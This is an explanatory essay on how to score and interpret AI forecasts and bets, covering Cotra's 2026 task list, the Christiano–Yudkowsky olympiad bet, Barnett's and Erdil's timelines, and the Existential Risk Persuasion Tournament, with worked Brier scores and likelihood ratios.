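When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes forecasts of 7% and 1% almost equally, but the logarithmic score penalizes the 1% forecast much more. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 7% matters, but it can let one very bad forecast outweigh a long and otherwise good record.

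### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January forecasts covered ten tasks as well as revenue and benchmarks. For each of five subjects, Cotra wrote an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by 31 December 2026, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Cotra (2026) graded all ten as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026*.

| Task | Chance given | Cotra's verdict in August |
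|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Achieved |
| Win at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, about as often as a top player | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not |
| Make a coherent four-minute video with a plot and two characters from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Very close |
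| Make a film of over ten minutes that Cotra can't easily tell from a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a two-hour visual novel (a simple game of choices) as good as the worst that sell | 80% | Probably achieved |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that matches or beats a named favourite | 20% | Not yet |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Achieved |
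| Write from scratch a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous, but beaten "in spirit" |

The olympiad verdict is the most certain, because several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. The Pokémon verdict needs a little more interpretation. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps spread over months, which is unlike how a typical ten-year-old plays. In June, Anthropic's newer model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to the time a child would take.

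Cotra added that Fable probably needed less computation than a child's brain. By Cotra's rough figures, a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, or 1.8 × 10^20 in 50 hours. A leading AI model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 operations for each token (a short piece of text). Fable could therefore have processed 450 million tokens before using as much computation as the child's brain.

The mathematics paper is an ambiguous case because AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra leans towards "achieved" because the forecast had been mainly about the mathematics. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October, so the dispute is now almost entirely about the writing.

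Cotra doesn't appear to have scored the ten tasks again. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) revisited how much AI speeds up AI research, the subject of a separate January forecast.

### How three verdicts change the score

A provisional Brier score can count the Pokémon, visual novel and olympiad tasks as achieved, and all the harder tasks except the paper as not achieved. That leaves the birthday party, the video and the paper open. The seven settled forecasts contribute 0.04 each, or 0.28 in total. Each open forecast adds 0.04 if the ruling favours Cotra and 0.64 if it doesn't, so each unfavourable ruling makes the ten-task average 0.06 higher than a favourable one would.

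The next table compares Cotra with a hypothetical sceptic who gave each easier task a 60% chance and each harder one 10%. Such a sceptic is plausible because people whose views Cotra respects had called the January forecasts somewhat too optimistic about AI.

| Ruling on the open tasks | Cotra | Sceptic | Constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and video achieved, paper not | 0.04 | 0.085 | 0.25 |
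| All three achieved | 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
| None achieved | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Paper achieved, party and video not | 0.22 | 0.205 | 0.25 |

Depending on how a judge rules on three tasks, Cotra's score runs from 0.04, which is excellent, to 0.22, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. The logarithmic score runs from 0.22 to 0.64, against 0.69 for answering 50% every time. Cotra beats the sceptic if the judge accepts all three tasks and loses if the judge rejects all three, so ambiguity in the three questions affects the result more than a real difference in the two people's expectations does.

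A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.16 on this list. The best score, 0.04, would mean that all ten forecasts had pointed the right way, although Cotra had expected only about eight to do so. That would suggest either luck or too little confidence. If the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get all ten right about 11% of the time and seven or fewer right about 32% of the time, so neither end of Cotra's range would be strong evidence of bad calibration.

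Cotra concluded in August that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of tasks achieved only weakly supports this, because the forecasts gave chances for the end of the year, not expected dates. Suppose AI was equally likely to achieve a task on any day until it did. A task with an 80% chance by the end of the year would then have had about a 62% chance by 13 August, and a task with a 20% chance would have had about 13%. On that assumption, Cotra should have expected three or four achieved tasks by that date, and the actual number was between three and six. Because AI improves during the year, fewer tasks should have been achieved early, so the August total looks somewhat fast. But the 30–50% figure must come mostly from Cotra's sense of how far ahead AI was in each subject, especially mathematics.

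### What AI could do and what anyone has seen it do

Cotra was unsure about the birthday party because every component seemed to exist, but nobody had publicly shown an AI doing the whole job. An agent might manage it if someone built a careful scaffold and paid for enough compute, but that could be more trouble and expense than a child's party is worth.

Cotra had partly anticipated this in the January post on Planned Obsolescence. If the budget mattered, Cotra would allow the AI to spend about as much as a person would charge for the same task. Where a test was impractical, Cotra would rely on friends who understand current AI well. These rules favour scoring forecasts by what AI could do, but Cotra applied that standard unevenly in August. Cotra suspected that people had heavily revised the AI-made visual novels on sale, but marked the task as probably achieved because a good scaffold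 could probably do it without human revision. The same argument would also have settled the birthday party task.

If a judge accepted only tasks that someone had seen an AI complete from start to finish, the visual novel would fail along with the party, the video and the paper, and Cotra would score 0.22. If the judge made an exception for the paper because of the mathematics, the score would be 0.28, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

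How strongly a lack of reports suggests that AI hasn't done a task depends on the task. Cotra reasoned that people clearly want automated wedding planning and that news of the first wedding planned entirely by AI would have spread. That argument is good, but it is weaker for a child's party, which few parents would report to anyone outside the family.

Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and linked to both conversations so readers could check them. Fable judged that the party had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable at first marked the four-minute video as achieved, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

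AI models can find evidence quickly, but the video shows why a person should inspect that evidence before accepting a verdict. Fable also had a possible conflict of interest, since its own Pokémon run was part of what Cotra was grading. Settings can affect the work too, and a payment problem left Sol on a faster setting for part of the conversation.

Measurements can be as ambiguous as tasks. By March, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) already considered the forecast of a 24-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks much too low, because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours after only two months. But METR's 95% range for that estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, was wider than Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile range for the forecast, 15 to about 40 hours.

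### Carlini's survey

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Carlini, a computer scientist, thought people with confident opinions about AI usually stated them too vaguely to refute. Respondents gave the probability of an event for half the questions, and for the other half a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to email respondents their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

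In February 2025, before any of the deadlines had arrived, Carlini (2025) reported that the respondents were overconfident. If everyone's 90% ranges were well calibrated, about 90% of them should contain the answer. Carlini could count how many ranges contained each possible answer. One question asked what share of the other participants the best available AI would beat in a programming contest. No answer fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the respondents had to be wrong. Carlini found similar overconfidence across the survey.

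This method relies on disagreement between respondents, so it can't show which of them were overconfident. Someone with a narrow range may have known more. But some respondents gave the AI no chance of reaching the top half of the contest, even though OpenAI's o1 model could probably already do so when they answered.

A similar calculation works for yes-or-no questions. On one such question, most people were very confident either that the event would happen or that it wouldn't. If half of a group says 95% and the other half says 5%, their average Brier score will be 0.45 whatever happens, much worse than if everyone had said 50%.

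Respondents could have avoided being wrong by giving enormous ranges. One did so on the value of the leading AI companies, with a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion. To discourage this, a scorer can penalise width as well as error. A standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which it misses. If the best AI beats 99% of the contestants, the rule gives these scores, with lower being better:

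| Range | Width | Distance missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 39 | 800 |

Carlini hoped to start resolving the questions whose answers were already clear in 2026, but no resolutions seem to have appeared. Some questions will be hard to settle. Carlini admitted having no idea how to get a good estimate for one of the 2027 questions, and regretted capping its answers at $3 trillion, a limit that many respondents reached for 2030. The cap may have made their stated ranges narrower than the ranges they believed. In the survey's last question, Carlini asked respondents what fraction of the questions would turn out to be bad.

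### What "partial" hides

The State of AI Report's predictions come without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The team marks each one as a hit, a miss or a partial, which means it was right in direction but failed a specific condition. A partial resembles Brooks's "hemming and hawing", but the report gives it half credit in one of its two accuracy figures.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks the ten predictions made in 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses, and gives a reason for each verdict. Accuracy is 20% if only hits count, 45% if partials get half credit, and 70% if partials count as hits. The five partials cover quite different situations.

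| Prediction | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from hypothesis to paper | Developers of three systems reported discoveries | Broad agreement that the discoveries mattered |
| An attack using deepfakes or AI agents triggers the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN | AI risks came before the UN Security Council in September | An attack that triggered an emergency debate |
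| A film made with significant use of AI wins major praise from audiences and sparks a backlash | A short film won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC refused to show it after a backlash | Broad acclaim |
| Opposition to data centres sways some of the 2026 elections | It became a campaign issue, and critics of data centres won primaries | The November results |
| Donald Trump issues an order banning state AI laws, which the Supreme Court finds unconstitutional | Trump signed an order against such laws | A Supreme Court ruling |

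As written, the predictions about the emergency debate and the Supreme Court were wrong, and anyone who had bet on either would have lost. The team graded the election prediction before anyone had voted, so it was still open. Only the predictions about the discovery and the film depended on a judge's opinion.

Half credit is especially generous to predictions with two parts. If each part has an independent 50% chance, both will come true 25% of the time and exactly one will come true 50% of the time. The forecaster therefore earns an average credit of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. That is the same average as for a one-part prediction with a 50% chance, although the two-part prediction is only half as likely to come true in full.

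The team has also graded inconsistently. Two predictions from 2023 had not come true a year later. One was that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 American election. The team marked it partial, commenting that there was still time. The other was that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The team marked it a miss, but gave almost the same reason, that it needed another year.

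At least one hit looks too generous. In 2021 the team predicted that small models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model cited as evidence scored 89.53%, against a record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. It missed both conditions, so the prediction is at best a partial under the team's own definition.

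Self-grading doesn't always err in the forecaster's favour. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* calls the State of AI Report team's score of five out of ten for the previous year "tough but fair" and agrees with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another reader, that the team could have got away with claiming seven. The team also publishes its misses and invites readers to challenge its verdicts. Still, forecasters can flatter their record without changing any grades by choosing which predictions to promote. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) includes the data centre prediction, although it says the official grade was partial.

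A careless search can also bias a grade. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a forecaster marks one prediction "probably D" after finding no popular forum post written by AI, but admits to not having looked very hard. The poor search hurt the forecaster, who had predicted that such a post would exist, but it would have given a hit to someone who had predicted the opposite.

### Protecting a score from its author

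An independent grader has less reason to be generous than the forecaster, but can still influence the result by choosing which forecasts to grade. Forecasters can limit this by listing in advance every prediction that will count. Two graders working separately are better than one, because their disagreements show which questions are ambiguous. When they disagree, publishing the score under each reading, such as 0.04 and 0.22 for Cotra, is more honest than averaging them.

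Forecasters also have to keep the wording of their forecasts fixed. In the January text on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compared AI's play at Slay the Spire 2 with that of "a top player". The version Cotra quoted and graded in August specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably an easier standard. The change made no difference in August, since AI had met neither standard, but it could by December.

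The State of AI Report's team says it never edits a prediction after publication, but according to its scorecard, the 2024 report broadened a prediction about a large AI company and a chip maker to "acquires or builds". The scorecard lists that prediction as a hit. With an archived copy of the original, readers could grade the narrower version.

A score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Always forecasting 50% is a reasonable baseline for Cotra's list, which was designed so that about half the tasks would succeed. It would be too easy to beat on a list of unlikely events, where someone who always said 10% would do well. The State of AI Report's team argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for its own record of 33 full hits in 69 predictions (48%), because most of the predictions were about unlikely events. That is fair, but nobody recorded how unlikely they seemed at the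 time. The record is impressive if outsiders would have given the predictions 30% on average, and so expected about 21 hits, but poor if they would have given them 60% and expected about 41.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes the need to guess how hard the questions were. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with skilled generalists, and Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The latest gap is so small relative to the variation between questions that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

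When questions are related, a forecaster's record contains less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests. Todd's two clear misses on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel were both benchmark scores that rose much faster than expected. Todd attributes the early errors largely to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so the two misses are closer to one mistake than two. Averaging by category, as the AI Futures Project did for *AI 2027*, keeps one such mistake from counting several times.

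Cotra's mix of easier and harder tasks partly protects against this problem. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each easier task has a 95% chance and each harder one has a 35% chance. If it is slow, the chances are 65% and 5%. Averaging the two cases gives 80% and 20%, as Cotra forecast.

| Tasks in the list | Expected Brier score if progress is fast | If progress is slow |
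|---|---|---|
| Five easier tasks only | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Five harder tasks only | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| All ten | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If a forecaster listed only the easier tasks, their record would look excellent or useless depending only on the speed of progress, even if their beliefs were the same. With all ten tasks, gains on one half offset losses on the other. The easier and harder tasks still need to differ enough in difficulty. Cotra now thinks the two video tasks were too similar, because most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film may lie in making four coherent minutes.

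## What a settled bet shows about AI timelines

The winner of a bet on AI collects the whole stake, but the outcome may be only weak evidence for the winner's view of AI timelines. To judge how strong it is, an observer has to compare how likely each side's view made that outcome. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds that the observer gave the two views beforehand:

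new odds on A against B = old odds × (probability of the outcome if A is right ÷ probability of the outcome if B is right)

If the outcome was equally likely under both views, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change, however impressive the AI's achievement is.

### A forecast of 8% against one of 16%

In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were looking for a disagreement about AI that could be settled soon. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students attempt six problems over two days, and staked only their credibility on it. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", though he had spent less time on the number. After emailing him,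 Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the likelihood ratio was 16 ÷ 8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had reached it, the ratio would have been 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. The table shows how each outcome should change an observer's trust in Yudkowsky's view, if the only alternative is Christiano's.

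| Trust in Yudkowsky's view beforehand | After a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Christiano counted the credit in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit for winning, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. An observer who started at even odds would have to see Yudkowsky win five independent bets like this one before being more than 95% sure of his view.

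Both men thought a gold unlikely, so the result also favours anyone who gave it a higher chance than they did. One reader of Christiano's post put the chance at 30%. By the same arithmetic, that reader gained almost as much credit over Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky gained over Christiano.

### Whether the 2025 result met the terms

Before the July 2025 contest, Christiano spelled out his terms in a comment on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Google's result, which Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, appears to satisfy those terms.

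| Christiano's term | Google's result |
|---|---|
| Enough fully correct answers for gold, with no partial credit | Five of six problems solved perfectly, for 35 of 42 points |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Within the limit, according to Google |
| Grading that looks defensible, even if the company does it | The contest's own coordinators graded the answers |
| A system chosen before 15 July and not adjusted after seeing the problems | Announced on 21 July, with no outside check of the system |

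The coordinators confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but they did not review the model or how Google had run it. Outsiders therefore could not rule out, for example, that Google had made many attempts and submitted the best. Christiano had promised to give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest and showed no clear sign of having adjusted the system. He confirmed the result, and Manifold resolved the question to Yes on 9 December.

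The forecasters had borrowed some of their rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, which also required the AI's code to be public before the contest. Google's system would have failed that condition, and so would OpenAI's, an unreleased experimental model that earned the same score. Yudkowsky had objected to the condition from the start because he wanted to forecast what AI could do.

Yudkowsky and Christiano never fully agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had written that the capability would exist "by end of 2025", while Christiano required a system built before the contest. Christiano said he would have put the probability at about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until December. That forecast would have lowered the likelihood ratio to 1.6 and the observer's trust in Yudkowsky from 67% to 62%. The disagreement didn't affect the outcome, because the gold came in July.

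Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rules usually took to be the sixth. Google's and OpenAI's systems both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth (Willison, 2025). Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold in only some of the four years, without the hardest problem, would change his mind somewhat less.

### How far a gold medal should move a timeline

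Before the outcome was known, Christiano also wrote how a gold medal would change his beliefs. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt transition would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%.

The first of these changes implies a likelihood ratio of 2, since the odds go from 1:3 to 2:3. Because he gave a gold an 8% chance overall, he must have thought it about 12.8% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040, and 6.4% likely if it wasn't. Three or four years without a gold should therefore have lowered his 25% to about 23.7%. A forecaster who would raise a probability a lot after a surprise should lower it slightly if the surprise doesn't happen.

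These numbers rest on the assumption that the olympiad forecasts followed from the two men's wider views, which Christiano doubted. He described his forecast as a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. It had little bearing on whether trends continue, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. It also had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer. His first draft had suggested that a gold medal should double the weight given to Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. After a reader replied that an increase of about 5% would be more reasonable, Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

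The size of this discount greatly affects how far an observer should update. If there is a one-in-four chance that the forecasts reflected the men's deeper views, and either view would otherwise have led to a forecast of 12%, the likelihood ratio is 13 ÷ 11. An observer who started at 50% should then move only to 54%.

In 2025 Christiano gave two reasons, unrelated to the pace of AI, why his forecast had been too low. He thought people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are, and he had competed in the olympiad himself. Yudkowsky had also picked the forecast he disagreed with most, and when two people bet where their probabilities differ most, one of them is likely to have made a mistake. But Christiano also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so part of the result was a real surprise about AI.

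### What Barnett's lost bet should have changed

The 2022 offer by Barnett and Besiroglu is harder to interpret, because it answered a claim that dangerous AI had more than a 30% chance of arriving within three to seven years. Critics were right that someone could hold this view and still refuse the bet. A reader might give short timelines a 30% chance, be certain that at least two of the seven milestones will happen in that case, and give that outcome a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%, so the reader should decline even the bet at equal stakes.

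The 2030 version was an even weaker test. A taker had to think the milestones at least 75% likely, so the same reader would have to give them a 64% chance even without short timelines. If the milestones then happened, the reader's belief in short timelines would rise from 30% to only 40%, compared with 60% for the 2026 version.

Barnett's concession in March 2023 may have made short AI timelines more likely, but it didn't establish them. A critic argued that he should accept the claim he had bet against, and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, because the bet had tested short timelines and failed to refute them. Passing a test makes a view more likely only to the extent that the result was less likely under other views. Someone who had given short timelines a 10% chance, and thought the milestones were certain to be met if short timelines were true and 50% likely if not, should have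 raised that chance to 18%.

Barnett replied that the answer depended on what the critic meant by AGI. If AGI meant software that scores very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it meant software that radically transforms human life, the date had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected a long gap between the two because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the effects of very capable software. These delays also explain why his most likely date for the transformation was about 2034, well before his median of 2047.

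This defence is coherent but has a weakness. Barnett had also decided that most of the bet's tests were easier than he had thought, which makes their results less informative. A forecaster who concludes this after every lost test could keep losing without changing his timelines.

Barnett did change his, though apparently not because he lost. Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, already gave the 2047 median in December 2022, three months before he conceded. He defined the event as a year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. His reasons included:

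- ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could learn to reason over many steps more easily than he had believed.
- He had built a forecasting model, and its median was 2037.
- He had underestimated the returns to making models larger and how quickly companies might raise their spending on training.
- He now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years, not 20.
- Almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates.

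Barnett has changed his mind little since. In an early 2025 podcast with Erdil, he put the median wait for 30% growth at 20 years or slightly longer, again about 2045 or later. He expected AI capable of causing such growth sooner, in 10 to 15 years or less. But he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and about as cheap to run as a human brain, would produce growth that fast.

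FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that most of the forecasters it tracked moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, but it named his partner in the bet, Besiroglu, as an exception. Both men lost the same bet on the same terms, so the loss alone can't explain either man's later timeline.

### Lifland and Erdil on what test scores mean

Barnett's dates for exam-passing AI and for transformed human life are 22 years apart. Much of the disagreement about AI timelines concerns that gap. Epoch AI illustrates the disagreement with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who has argued for much later dates. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmark scores are about progress towards AGI. They could therefore make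 the same forecast for a benchmark, in which case the result would not favour either view (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Lifland expects AI to automate AI research first, and progress to speed up sharply after that. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), he and his *AI 2027* co-authors say they expect AI to transform the world radically within the next decade. On this view, high scores on coding and research tasks matter a great deal because they bring the automation of research closer.

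Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, thinks that automating research is about as hard as automating other office work, and that AI researchers would soon run short of computing power and data for experiments. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that progress in AI software will speed up tenfold within a decade without a large increase in computing power. Erdil's median estimate is that fully automating remote work will take about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less.

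Jobs that people could do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and Erdil estimates the world total at about $20 trillion. AI that did all this work might earn roughly that much, so Erdil asks when Nvidia's revenue, used as a measure of the whole AI industry, would reach that level.

| Assumption about Nvidia's revenue | Time to reach $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| It keeps growing at the same percentage rate | 7 to 8 years |
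| The growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling | Decades |
| It keeps adding about $80 billion a year, as it had since early 2023 | Centuries |

Erdil thinks the middle assumption is the most plausible. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dot-com boom.

Erdil also relies on Moravec's paradox, which says that skills nearly everyone has, such as handling objects or adapting a plan, are often the hardest to build into machines. The 2022 bet's outcome fits this argument loosely. The milestones that AI clearly met were a mathematics test and a mathematics contest. Nobody publicly demonstrated the dishwashing robot, but there was little reason to do so.

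Some of the evidence since then counts against Erdil. In the podcast, he illustrated AI's poor planning with a Claude model that took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game. In June 2026, a newer Claude model finished a whole Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

Revenue is more important than mathematics scores, because Erdil called it the most informative surprise and considered the scores close to irrelevant. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from November 2023, three forecasters estimated how long it would take before AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil recalls suggesting then that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $81 billion in under three years.

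Erdil's estimate had already fallen before that. In the podcast it had dropped from 40 years to about 30, and in the April 2025 essay it was about 20 for a similarly worded event. Erdil attributed the first 10-year drop to almost a year and a half of evidence, but the podcast and the essay also differ by about 10 years and date from the same spring. A forecaster's median can vary this much with the wording or the occasion, so a small change after a bet may not mean anything.

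Lifland and Kokotajlo react to different evidence. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4.5 for Lifland and 4 for Kokotajlo, after new models kept up the recent pace. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an AI must handle to replace human coders, from three years to one. A new model could therefore bring their dates forward but leave Erdil's unchanged until customers start paying for it.

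Barnett asked Erdil in the podcast whether someone whose revisions all go in one direction should "update all the way" to the shorter timelines. The question is reasonable, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Erdil answered that there had been too few revisions to show a bias. Other forecasters' revisions have gone in both directions. FutureSearch found that several forecasters, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, moved to later dates during 2025, and that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

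### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A few bets between individuals can't show whether good short-term forecasters hold particular views about the long term. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was an attempt to find out with a larger group. Its 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament had 172 questions about threats to humanity, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, with the likelihood ratio in the last column.

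| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If the four results were independent, an observer could multiply the ratios to get about 65, enough to move from even odds to more than 98% in the experts' favour. But faster progress in language models probably explains all four. If they count as a single surprise, the average ratio of 2.5 is a better guide, and the observer should move only to about 72%. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between. Even the experts gave each result less than an even chance, so the table is better evidence that both groups underestimated AI than that the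 experts understood it.

Results on climate technology suggest another explanation for the experts' lead. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by more than the superforecasters did. People who work on a technology may expect more progress in it, which would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

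Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor people who expect past patterns to continue, but the dispute about AI timelines is about whether they will.

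The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that the more accurate forecasters worried either more or less about human extinction than the others did.

The result doesn't show that skill at short-term forecasting is useless for long-term questions, partly because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and concern about AI were 0.25, but only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflected skill and the rest luck. The expected observed correlation would then be 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations up to 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.25.

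The accuracy scores also combined AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, and someone can be good at forecasting one of these subjects and poor at another. Finally, an estimate of risk is different from a timeline, because two people who both expect AGI in 2030 may disagree about whether it will kill anyone. The AI Digest's survey compared forecasters by timeline and also found no significant difference in accuracy, but it covered only one year.

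More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some about employment and the software industry's share of the American economy. These are closer to what Lifland and Erdil disagree about than any of the four AI results so far.

### Bets that would separate the views better

A bet separates two views well if either outcome would shift an observer's opinion. The next table assumes the observer starts with even odds between the two views, and shows how much they should trust the winning side afterwards. One row uses a tournament question for 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The last two rows are invented examples.

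| Event | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Trust in the higher forecaster if it happens | Trust in the lower forecaster if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 67% | 52% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 52% |
| Invented | 67% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Invented | 60% | 10% | 86% | 69% |

Bets on events that both sides consider unlikely usually provide almost no information, because the event usually doesn't happen. Partly for this reason, Christiano would have preferred a forecast nearer to 50%, but he and Yudkowsky could not find one.

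Bets on economic growth test the disagreement about AI's effects more directly. In July 2023 Barnett made one with Caplan, who gives the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043, almost the same event he used to define his 2047 median. He risks $500 against $2,000, with both amounts invested in a stock index from the start, so he needs a 20% chance of winning to break even on average. This bet tests the belief that his 2022 offer left out, but its deadline is about 16 years away.

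The bet that MacAskill's side made with Moll and Ho in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* should be settled by the end of 2033. The result would favor either people who expect upheaval within a decade or people like Erdil, who expect it later. But a win for Moll and Ho would not show that AI had remained weak, since regulation or a shortage of computing power could also hold growth back.

Growth bets work less well between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both expect AI to transform the world and they disagree about what will happen first. Christiano forecast a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful before it produces years of rapid growth. He could therefore win early only if the end of the world already looked close, and he would then have little time to benefit from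 winning.

A conditional bet would be better for Lifland and Erdil. It would apply only if AI first reached an agreed capability, such as completing software tasks that take people a month, and would otherwise be void. The bettors would then forecast whether American output per hour grows by more than 5% in any of the next three calendar years. They would not need to agree on how fast capabilities will improve, and their forecasts could well be as far apart as the 60% and 10% in the table.

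Bettors could add a yearly bet on Nvidia's revenue. Erdil wrote in 2025 that it would be surprising if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for the next eight years. Each further doubling would therefore weaken Erdil's view, and the first year without one would support it.
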